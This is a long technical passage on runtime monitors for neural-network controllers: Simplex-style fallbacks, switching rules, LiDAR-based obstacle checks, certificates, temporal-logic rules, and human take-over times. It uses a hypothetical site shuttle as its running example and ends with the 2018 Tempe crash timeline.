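For the shuttle, the emergency stop is the easier of these designs to assess, because the program either brakes fully or does nothing. The designer could place a filter in front of it so that standing passengers rarely experience an emergency stop. Because the filter would be there for passengers' comfort, only the emergency stop would need the full safety assessment.

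### Handing control back to the network

Suppose the shuttle has stopped 1 m in front of the kneeling worker. At zero speed, the switching distance is only about 8 cm, so the rule alone would let the network resume driving at once. The network still doesn't recognise the worker, because its failure is systematic and the scene hasn't changed. It would accelerate until the monitor braked again, and the shuttle would creep towards the worker in jerks. Handing control back to the network therefore has to require a stricter condition than leaving it in control. For example, the program could wait until the scanner has found the next 10 m clear for 3 s.

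A gap between the condition for switching to the safe controller and the condition for returning to the network also prevents rapid switching in machines that never stop. The safe controller brings the machine well inside the recoverable region before the network resumes. If the situation itself may have caused the failure, the designer can require a person to release the machine, though the machine then has to wait for that person.

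### Simulating each proposed command

The shuttle's rule treats every object ahead the same way. On a bend, a parked forklift 12 m ahead may be well outside the path the shuttle is about to take, and the rule would still stop the shuttle. A monitor can avoid this by simulating the network's proposed command.

Every 0.1 s, the program takes the network's steering and drive command and calculates where the shuttle would be at the next check if it followed that command. It then simulates a full stop from there. If the shuttle wouldn't hit anything the scanner has found, the program lets the command through and stores the simulated stop as a plan. If the shuttle would hit something, or if the calculation isn't finished in time, the program carries out the plan it stored at the previous check. That plan is safe because the program already tested it from this position.

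*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) extends this approach to unverified fallbacks. The program that proposes the fallback may be wrong, because the monitor tests each sequence of commands before relying on it. This makes the proof simpler, but the monitor has to do much more work while the machine runs and finish it before each decision is due. One of the paper's two case studies is collision avoidance for groups of F-16 aircraft, with a neural-network controller and more than a hundred variables.

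One simulation is enough only if the model predicts the motion exactly. If the shuttle's deceleration could be anywhere between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s², the monitor has to cover every possible path. On a straight road, it can do this by simulating the weakest braking. On a bend, grip also affects the shuttle's path, so the monitor has to calculate every position the shuttle could reach, which engineers call *reachability analysis*. Jäger and colleagues point out that such calculations are often too slow for a small on-board computer, and that the approximations accumulate, so the calculated set keeps growing and the monitor intervenes needlessly. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of checking whether a backup plan remains available.

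### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two machines with a Simplex architecture. In both, the network and the monitor run on one computer, and a hypervisor separates them.

The first machine is a pendulum whose pole is balanced upright on a rotating arm. Its state consists of four numbers, the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole. The neural controller is small, with 769 parameters and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It learned to balance the pole in a simulation. The fallback is a linear controller, which multiplies each number's deviation from its target by a fixed factor and adds the results.

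The linear controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it can recover the pole. Nobody can calculate this region exactly, so Nesti and colleagues estimated it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that lies inside the true region. An index runs from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the linear controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. In the example run, the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched in time for the linear controller to recover it.

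This monitor tests the current state and doesn't predict the next one, which corresponds to switching the shuttle at 15.5 m instead of 17.1 m. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require this prediction. They left it out because little computing time was available and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. In their experiments, the pendulum never left the true region in a single step. They also varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent, sampled the edge of the ellipsoid, and found no state from which the linear controller couldn't recover, which is good evidence but not a proof.

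In 10,000 samples, commands from the network took up to 3.976 ms to arrive, which left little margin in the 4 ms control cycle. The monitor also switches to the linear controller if no fresh command arrives, so a late command can't leave the pendulum without control.

The second machine is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide. A laser scanner measures the distances ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, and the neural controller turns these three distances into a speed and a turning rate. The monitor divides the space around the rover into three zones. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an object is in the outermost zone and to 1 m/s when one is in the middle zone. If an object is in the innermost zone, the monitor stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again.

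Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones by driving the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms scanner cycle. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and entered the outer zones, where the monitor limited its speed. It reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

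The side zones are weaker. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because wider ones would have caused many false alarms in such a narrow corridor. They argue that this is acceptable because the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover happened to pass the test, but a monitor shouldn't rely on a limit inside the network it checks. Enforcing the 1 m/s limit in the monitor would remove this dependence. The network and the monitor also use the same scanner distances, so one bad reading can cause errors in both.

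Nesti and colleagues give no overall figure for how much the monitors reduce performance. The speed limits didn't slow the undisturbed rover, because the network drives at 1 m/s or less anyway. In the attack run, the monitor slowed the rover in both bends and on part of the straight. The demand on computing power is clearer, since the safety side took one of four processor cores on the pendulum and two of four on the rover. The tests also can't show what a user gains from the network. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a linear controller can balance the pendulum by itself.

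### Larger safe regions and a wrong model

An ellipsoid is quick to check but often much smaller than the true region, so the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. Jäger and colleagues calculated larger regions for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The robot's fallback, a conventional program, steers it back to the path.

They first computed a small ellipse of position and heading errors in which the fallback provably reduces every deviation. They then divided the remaining states into cells. For each cell, a program calculated every course the robot could take under the fallback over 3.5 s. If all stayed within 1 m of the path and ended in the ellipse, the program marked the cell as safe. Otherwise it split the cell and tried again.

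The result depends on how sharply the path bends, so they repeated the calculation for separate ranges of curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and applies only the matching regions. The advance calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting of the fallback. The check on the robot took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, in a 50 ms cycle.

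Jäger and colleagues also used two versions of the fallback, a slow one with a larger safe region and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, with both available, the faulty controller could stray an average of 0.44 m from the path before the monitor switched to a fallback. With only one available, the average was 0.41 m or 0.39 m, depending on the version, so the gain from having both was small.

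A larger problem was that the monitor worked much less well on the real robot than in simulation. In each test, a deliberate fault made the main controller steer the wrong way. The monitor predicted the robot's state one cycle ahead and switched to the fallback if that state was outside the safe region. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the robot never deviated by more than 1 m. With the same one-cycle prediction, the real robot's maximum deviations were 5.4 to 11.4 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays.

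Predicting 15 cycles (0.75 s) ahead kept the real robot within the 0.7 m limit in every setting. With 10 cycles, each fallback on its own stayed within the limit, but the two combined reached 1.04 and 1.11 m on two of the three test circles. With 12 cycles and a neural network as the main controller, the robot stayed within 0.42 m in three runs on an outdoor track. The longer predictions act as a safety margin, which Jäger and colleagues found by trial. The original proof doesn't cover the real robot, and a different surface might need a different margin.

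The shuttle can fail in the same way. If the program assumes braking at 4 m/s² but a wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², a shuttle that begins an emergency stop 17.1 m from the worker will still be moving at 5.4 m/s when it reaches them. This can happen even if the network does nothing unusual and the program has no coding errors.

A second monitor can check the model itself. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes ModelPlex, a method that generates two checks from a proven model. One tests whether each proposed command is safe according to the model, and the other tests whether the machine moves as the model predicts. On the shuttle, the program could measure the deceleration at every ordinary stop and lower the speed limit as soon as a measurement falls below 4 m/s². This helps only if the shuttle brakes on the slippery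 stretch before it meets somebody there.

### When no safe state is within reach

A monitor can keep the machine within the recoverable states only if the machine starts in one. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a container 8 m in front of the shuttle, which is travelling at 10 m/s. Even if the monitor brakes at once, the shuttle hits the worker at 7.7 m/s. No rule about visible objects could have prevented this. The designer has to assume that somebody is standing at the edge of the scanner's view. Where containers limit that view to 8 m, the shuttle may drive at no more than about 6.3 m/s.

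In other places, stopping is an unsafe fallback. If a railway siding crosses the site, for example, a shuttle that stops on the rails is in danger. The monitor then needs another rule that keeps the shuttle off the crossing until there is enough free space beyond the rails for its whole length.

Sinha and colleagues generalize this kind of rule. They define a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the machine stays safe without the perception that has failed. For a drone, one such state is being landed in a suitable field. At every step, the controller plans the normal route so that the machine can still reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the sensors that remain reliable. The drone may therefore have to take a longer route past open fields, even if it never needs to land in one.

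### When the limits are too tight

The distance in the last row of the switching table, 33.8 m, is safe on a wet road with somebody walking towards the shuttle. If the program applies it all year, the shuttle slows down for almost everything on a busy site. Under the same assumptions, a clear distance of 10 m allows only 4.2 m/s, so if there is usually something about 10 m ahead, the shuttle usually drives at about that speed, even if the network commands a higher one. TR 5469 warns about this problem with crude limits.

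The designer can detect this by recording how often the monitor, rather than the network, sets the speed. If the monitor sets it for most of a trip, either the limit is wrong or the shuttle doesn't need a network to control its speed.

The monitor can use looser limits when it has more information, as the curvature ranges of Jäger and colleagues show. The shuttle could use the wet-road value only when a rain sensor or a recent braking test indicates that the road is slippery. But the monitor then depends on that information. Jäger and colleagues found that averaging the curvature over a long stretch of path can hide a sharp bend, while averaging over a short stretch lets measurement noise trigger false alarms.

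Lin and colleagues loosen the limits differently, by letting a simulated racing car break its long-term condition, which concerns reaching the next point on the route, as long as a reachability calculation shows that the car won't hit anything in the near future. The fallback takes over only when this check fails. This avoids many small interventions, but the car temporarily loses its long-term guarantee.

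A third approach is to train the filter's parameters. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, argue that filters with fixed, hand-tuned parameters are often too cautious because they don't adapt to the controller. They start from a valid barrier function and train the controller and the parameters of the barrier condition together. In their simulations, the trained controllers reliably satisfied the safety limits. On the shuttle, the trained parameter could be α. A badly chosen α would make the ride slow or jerky but in theory not unsafe, if h and the model it relies on are correct. The designer would still have to write and verify h by conventional means.

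### When a correct rule gets a wrong position

Every rule so far depends on the monitor having the machine's correct position. Suppose the shuttle's position estimate lags 8 m behind its true position. The monitor then applies the loading dock's 3 m/s cap 8 m too late. If the shuttle should have started braking 14.4 m before the dock, it starts only 6.4 m before the dock and arrives at about 8.5 m/s. Tests of the rule will not reveal this fault if the testers enter correct positions.

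Sinha and colleagues simulated a related failure with an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images, and a conventional controller steered by that estimate. The network was trained on images of clear mornings. When rain began after 20 s, the estimates immediately became wrong, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

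A monitor that compared the same estimate with the runway's width would probably not have helped. The controller steers until the estimated deviation is close to zero, so the estimate would have placed the aircraft near the centre line even as it rolled onto the grass.

The monitor therefore needs a measurement that stays correct when the network's perception fails. A laser scanner can provide such a measurement of the distance to an object without recognising what the object is. Other safety rules depend on facts that are harder to measure, such as which lane the shuttle is in. Two extensions of Sha's design, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, add checks on the perception itself.

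## Checking what the network sees without a second network

A rule like "stop before the obstacle" works only if something has detected the obstacle, and on many machines a neural network does this. A conventional program can't repeat the network's work without a complete specification of a pedestrian. But the shuttle has to stop for anything solid in its path, pedestrian or not, and a conventional program can check for solid objects.

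### Narrowing the question

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal collisions of vehicles under automated control for which investigators published reports. In three, the vehicle did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in its path. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. These lapses did not necessarily cause the collisions, but in each case the vehicle needed only to detect that something was there, not to identify it.

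Bansal and colleagues then remove everything from the perception task that avoiding a collision doesn't require. Suppose the objects on the site occupy the areas O₁, O₂ and so on up to O_M. The shuttle avoids them all if its position x always satisfies

x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M.

The right-hand side is a single area made up of all the ground that something occupies. A program can stay out of it without knowing what the objects are or where one ends and the next begins. Their height matters only if the shuttle might fit underneath, as with an overhead sign. Objects hidden behind a wall don't matter while they stay there, because a vehicle that avoids the wall avoids them too.

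An obstacle's distance matters most. If the program places an obstacle too close, the shuttle only loses time. The designer therefore needs a strict limit on how much the program can overestimate the distance, and includes that limit in the switching distance as before. For each obstacle, the program keeps only its distance and a line on the road that the vehicle can't cross without hitting it.

The narrower question also loses information, because an object's type indicates how it may move. The shuttle's switching distance of 23.3 m allows for a worker walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s would require about 34 m. A program that can't tell a cyclist from a crate has to use the longer distance for both, unless it measures their speed over several scans.

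### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex runs a conventional obstacle detector alongside the trained network. The network drives unless the detector finds a critical obstacle that the network has missed, in which case the monitor brakes the vehicle to a full stop.

The detector uses a *LiDAR*, a laser scanner that sends out beams at several fixed angles, one above the other, and measures how far each travels before it hits something. An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering separates the road from obstacles in four steps:

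1. It takes one vertical column of measured points and assumes that the lowest point lies on the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.
4. It marks every point above that one in the column as well.

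Because these steps are simple, Bansal and colleagues can prove when the detector must succeed. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the same upright surface. The slope is 0° on the road in front of the surface and 90° between the two hits. It rises from 0° to 90° in two changes, so at least one change is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

The detector can miss a low object that only one beam hits. Suppose the shuttle's scanner is mounted 2 m above the road and its beams are 0.4° apart. At 17.1 m, one beam hits an object 5 cm above the road, and the beam below it meets the road about 0.6 m closer to the shuttle. The slope between these points is only 5°, so the detector treats the object as road.

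At that distance, neighbouring beams are about 12 cm apart, so two of them always hit an object at least 24 cm high. At 40 m, the object has to be 56 cm high. Bansal and colleagues call this relationship a *detectability model*. In its simplest form, it guarantees detection if

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the object's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the scanner.

The designer can use this model to set a speed limit. A worker lying on the road may be only 20 cm high, and two beams are certain to hit the worker only within about 14 m. A designer who relies on the two-beam case therefore has to limit the shuttle to 8.9 m/s. At that speed, the shuttle can stop within 14 m even if the network accelerates the shuttle until the next check.

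The guarantee requires every beam that hits something solid to return a measurable reflection, which excludes rain, smoke and fog as well as extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. It also requires at least one beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle. With one scanner that Bansal and colleagues use as an example, the nearest point where a beam hits the road is 6.7 m away, so closer obstacles need extra sensors mounted lower down. They estimate that haze cuts a scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, limiting the shuttle to about 6 m/s, and to 0.75 m in dense fog, limiting it to about 1 m/s.

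In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested the design in a driving simulator, where a trained network called TransFuser++ drove the car. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone hit it in all 10 runs, while Perception Simplex stopped the car in time every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, close to the car's own, the network alone drove past safely in every run, but Perception Simplex completed only one of 10 because unnecessary braking ended the other nine.

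Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence on their own. A system that fails in a quarter of such situations would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The runs also took place in daylight and clear weather, with no traffic and only stationary obstacles. The proof is better evidence, but it also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car.

### Certified Control

Needless stops like these fit the argument in *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, that a monitor should be verifiable, honest and sound, but can't be all three if it relies on its own simplified perception. "Honest" means that it intervenes only when necessary, and "sound" means that it keeps the vehicle safe in a wide range of typical conditions. In falling snow, for example, a simple monitor might brake if at least 10 per cent of the LiDAR points are close. It would miss a motorcycle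 that covers fewer points, but a much lower threshold would make it brake for snowflakes. A program that can tell a motorcycle from snow is harder to verify.

Perception Simplex makes this trade-off by excluding difficult weather and stopping more often than necessary. Certified Control instead requires the main controller to submit a *certificate* with every proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but can't alter or invent any. A small program then checks whether the evidence is sufficient, which is easier than finding the evidence.

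To drive straight ahead, the controller submits LiDAR points beyond the stopping distance as its certificate. Each point shows that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the width and height of the lane, that every row of the scan within the lane is represented, and that no horizontal gap between them is too wide. In snow, the controller leaves out the reflections from snowflakes. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves that out too, the missing points create a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate, so the filtering mistake leads to an intervention rather than a collision.

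Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor correctly accepted certificates for a clear path. When they hung up plastic cables to simulate thin branches and made the controller filter them out, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller. A certificate is about 3 kilobytes and takes tens of milliseconds to check.

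The permitted gap determines what the monitor can miss. One setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m and at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, so at the longer distance it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The same angular gap spans 16 cm at the shuttle's switching distance of 17.1 m and 32 cm at the wet-road distance of 33.8 m. A person standing side-on may be narrower than 32 cm, so the designer would have to require denser points. The LiDAR can also miss a thin horizontal object, such as the arm of a parking barrier, if it lies between two rows of the scan.

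Chow and colleagues also built a certificate for lane detection. The controller submits a camera image and two curves as its estimate of the lane lines. The monitor tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and then whether they match bright lines or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane estimates, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected correct estimates when other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, nearly twice the shuttle's 0.1 s cycle.

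In another test, they put one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that the two looked like lane lines to the camera. This recreated an incident in which a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a reflection on the barrier for a lane line. The monitor required LiDAR points on both lines and rejected the certificate because one line wasn't on the ground. But the controller calculated where the ground was, and the monitor could not check that calculation.

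These are all demonstrations of individual cases, without rates of missed detections or false alarms. The method also needs a controller that can supply evidence. The shuttle's network outputs only steering and drive commands, so the designer would have to add a program that selects LiDAR points for the certificate. That program wouldn't need verification, because the monitor checks the points it selects.

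### Temporal rules for a taxiing aircraft

Sometimes a conventional program can't measure what the network estimates, but can still check whether the estimates behave plausibly over time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies the R2U2 monitor to a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and a conventional controller steers by these estimates.

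Engineers write R2U2's rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about order and duration. One rule tolerates a heading estimate outside ±10° if it lasts less than 2 s, because the controller can absorb a brief error. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, give a longer list, which includes these rules:

| Rule | What the monitor needs | Failure it can reveal |
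|---|---|---|
| The aircraft must not be far to one side and keep pointing further that way for 10 s | Network outputs | A steady drift off the runway |
| The outputs must not jump, or stay constant for long | Network outputs | An erratic or frozen network |
| The first position estimate must match the known starting point | Network outputs and navigation system | A wrong estimate at the start |
| The system may operate only from 9:00 to 14:30 | A clock | Light unlike that in the training images |
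| Dirt must not cover a sensitive part of the image for long | Camera image | A blocked view |

The clock rule is the simplest of these. The training images all came from 9:00. In the simulated afternoon, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the network stopped working properly. A program can prevent this by checking the time, without having to detect the shadow. The rule's 14:30 limit looks too late, though. He and Schumann found that performance dropped after 14:00, and in the earlier study results were satisfactory only until about 13:00.

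The dirt rule shows how engineers can avoid some false alarms. They placed a black square at different positions in the simulated camera image and mapped where it disturbed the steering. Most positions made little difference, but some near the horizon and close to the front wheel were dangerous. In operation, a conventional program locates the dirt and compares its position with this map. He and Schumann had two networks, one better overall and one less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor can switch to the second network before it resorts to a fallback. Because the second network is no more verified than the first, the safety of this switch depends on how complete the rules are.

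Waiting before raising an alarm can let the aircraft drift far from the centre line. One of the rules limits the aircraft to 5 m/s. If it holds a heading error of 10° at that speed, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s and is 8.7 m further from the centre line after 10 s. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, a similar network from Boeing, whose main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. At this rate of drift, an aircraft that starts on the line would exceed that limit after 1.7 s.

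The two R2U2 studies use a much looser criterion in their main tests, a maximum deviation of 40 feet (12.2 m). In one experiment with varied starting positions, about half of the runs stayed within that limit. Almost none stayed within 30 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. These figures measure the performance of the network and its controller, not of the monitor. The studies explain how to build such a monitor, but neither reports how many failures R2U2 caught, how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

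Most of the rules also rely on the network's own outputs. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line and its estimates vary smoothly, these rules don't detect the error. The aircraft that Sinha and colleagues simulated in the rain could fail this way. The listed rules compare the network's position estimate with the navigation system's only at the start of the run. Comparing them throughout the run would catch more errors if the navigation system were accurate enough.

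Another approach is to have the network estimate more values than the machine needs and test whether they agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses signals from extra satellites to detect one that is inconsistent with the rest. The landing network marks several points of the runway in the camera image. A conventional program then computes the aircraft position that best fits all the points, and rejects the result if the points are still too far from where they should appear from that position. This check can detect one misplaced point, but it would miss errors that are consistent across all the points, as they might be if the network marked the wrong runway.

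Engineers can also apply temporal rules to the camera images themselves. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this, but it needs a pretrained network to convert the images into numbers first, so part of the check is learned.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex stopped for obstacles in the next lane because its detector doesn't locate lanes. The driving network estimates lane positions, but safety standards don't let a monitor rely on an unverified output. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use such an output if it is independent of the function the monitor protects, which here is obstacle detection.

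Bansal and colleagues define independence using a diagram with an arrow from each function to every function that can inherit its faults. An output is independent of obstacle detection if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other. Lane detection, for example, is independent of obstacle detection if neither uses the other's result.

The monitor can't safely use the output of a function that also feeds the obstacle detector. Suppose a trained filter removes snow from the LiDAR data and also removes a kneeling worker. A monitor using the filtered data would miss the worker, as the network would. Bansal and colleagues prove that using such an output breaks Perception Simplex's guarantee. They also exclude functions that depend on obstacle detection, such as route planning, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

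The original guarantee provably still holds when the outputs are independent. If the network misses an obstacle but detects the lanes correctly, the probability that a fault reaches the driving command is zero, as long as the LiDAR detector is working within its limits.

The guarantee doesn't apply when lane detection also fails. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous command, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The table below shows the probability of a dangerous command when both functions fail. Its last column uses invented values of f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

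| Design | Probability when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

The formulas don't ensure that the extra risk is marginal, although Bansal and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose the network misses the kneeling worker and also places the edge of the shuttle's lane a metre too far to one side, so that the worker appears to be outside it. Perception Simplex would still brake, whereas Synergistic Simplex might only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues reply that a vehicle with wrong lane information is in danger anyway and that Perception Simplex doesn't guarantee its safety either. They are right about the formal guarantee, but the older design would still be safer for the worker.

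How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which their definition of independence doesn't determine. Two functions can have no path between them and still fail together, for example when a low sun dazzles the camera they share. In the simulator tests, both outputs came from the same trained network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise designers not to assume that failures are independent and to base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible.

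The lane information reduced false alarms. With it, the monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. In the test with an obstacle in the next lane, the car completed seven of 10 runs, compared with one under Perception Simplex. It also stopped in time in all 10 runs with an obstacle in its own lane. The tests assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they did not cover the case in which both functions fail.

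Synergistic Simplex also sends information in the other direction, which is easier to justify. When the monitor rejects a command, it sends the obstacle's location to the network's planner and requests a new command. It checks the new command as well and brakes if that is also unsafe, so it never relies on the planner for safety. TransFuser++ can't accept such information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part separately, with a different simulator and planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in which the network had missed an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid stopping.

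### What no known rule can check

All these checks depend on something a conventional program can measure, such as a distance, a duration or the position of a line. Chow and colleagues consider their lane certificate inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one, because lane lines are a social convention and not a physical obstacle. Even the LiDAR certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, although for the shuttle the only consequence is a needless stop.

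The missing information can be dangerous when the network interprets gestures. Suppose a marshal on the site raises a hand to stop the shuttle because a crane is about to swing a load over the road. A program could measure the angle of the marshal's arm, but the same movement might be a greeting or a signal to the lorry behind. If the network classifies it as permission to proceed, the shuttle drives past the marshal and under the load. The geometric detector does not trigger the brakes because nothing solid is in the shuttle's path.

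Diagnosis from an image presents the same problem. If a network classifies an X-ray as healthy, a conventional program can check that the image is sharp and belongs to the right patient. But nobody knows a simple measurement of the image that would settle whether a faint shadow is a tumour, which is the question the network was meant to answer.

The designer can restrict operation to avoid such cases. Whenever the crane is working, the site could close the road to the shuttle with a barrier that the scanner detects. The shuttle would be available less often, but it would not need to interpret gestures.

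The designer can also add a different sensor that measures the missing fact directly. The marshal could carry a radio switch that lets the shuttle proceed only while the switch is transmitting, so a flat battery stops the shuttle. For the X-ray, a biopsy provides information the image doesn't contain, though it is too invasive to perform on every patient.

If neither is practical, a person has to make the judgement. An operator in a control room could watch the marshal on video and release the shuttle by hand. As long as the shuttle stays stopped until then, the operator can take a minute to decide.

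## Using a person as the check

An attendant who rides in a moving shuttle and watches for the network's mistakes has only seconds to respond, unlike the operator of a stopped shuttle, and must go through four stages in that time. The times below are assumed for a case where a worker is kneeling on the road ahead.

| Stage | What the attendant does | Time | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looks at the road and sees a shape | 1.0 s | 10 m |
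| Understanding | Recognises a person and realises that the shuttle isn't slowing down | 0.6 s | 6 m |
| Deciding | Chooses to stop the shuttle instead of waiting for the network | 0.4 s | 4 m |
| Acting | Reaches for the stop button and presses it | 0.5 s | 5 m |

These times add up to 2.5 s. With the 0.3 s that the brakes take to build up, the shuttle needs 10 × 2.8 + 12.5 = 40.5 m to stop. With a program that checks every 0.1 s, it needs 17.1 m, even if the network accelerates the shuttle until the next check. If the network accelerated it at 2 m/s² while the attendant was reacting, the shuttle would need about 64 m, so a program should at least cap the speed.

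Understanding can take much longer than 0.6 s, because the attendant has to judge what the network is about to do. Suppose the network normally starts braking 25 m before an obstacle. An attendant who waits to see whether it brakes has only 9.5 m, or less than a second, before the last point at which a stop is possible. Deciding and pressing the button take 0.9 s, which leaves almost no time to notice that the shuttle isn't slowing down. Attendants who decide before the 25 m point will often interrupt a network that was about to brake correctly. The designer can avoid this conflict by making the network brake earlier, so that the attendant has time to notice a failure to brake and respond.

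### Measured take-over times

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how long drivers need to take control from an automated car. They counted the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, was 2.72 s. The table applies some of these averages to the shuttle.

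| Condition | Mean take-over time | Distance to stop from 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 42.7 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 38.0 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 55.0 m |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 51.6 m |

The assumed 2.5 s is therefore close to the average, but a designer shouldn't use an average as a limit. The standard deviation of 1.45 s measures how much the averages differ between conditions, so it gives little information about the slowest driver in any of them. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer, and that the analysis did not cover how well they took over.

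Reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose the times of the shuttle's attendants follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, with a mean of 2.7 s and a standard deviation of 1.35 s. About four in ten responses would then be slower than the mean. One in 20 would take longer than 5.2 s, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 68 m. If the attendant can see only 30 m ahead, the designer has to limit the shuttle to about 4.9 m/s for 19 out of 20 responses to be fast enough.

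The averages also depend on the test setup. In the most extreme case, participants given a 60 s countdown took 19.8 s on average, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry. In direct comparisons, drivers were 1 s faster the second time they took over. An attendant on the shuttle may work for months without having to intervene, so results from a first take-over are more relevant than those from a practised one. A sound or vibration made drivers about 1.4 s faster than a purely visual request, although few studies compared the two.

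Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses recordings of ordinary driving in cars with Level 2 automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Drivers often intervene without any request from the car, so the analysis measures their first action relative to the moment the automation switched off. That doesn't show how long a danger had been visible before the driver noticed it, and the shuttle's attendant has to notice a danger before doing anything about it.

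### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

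| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at about this time |
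| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Takes hold of the steering wheel |

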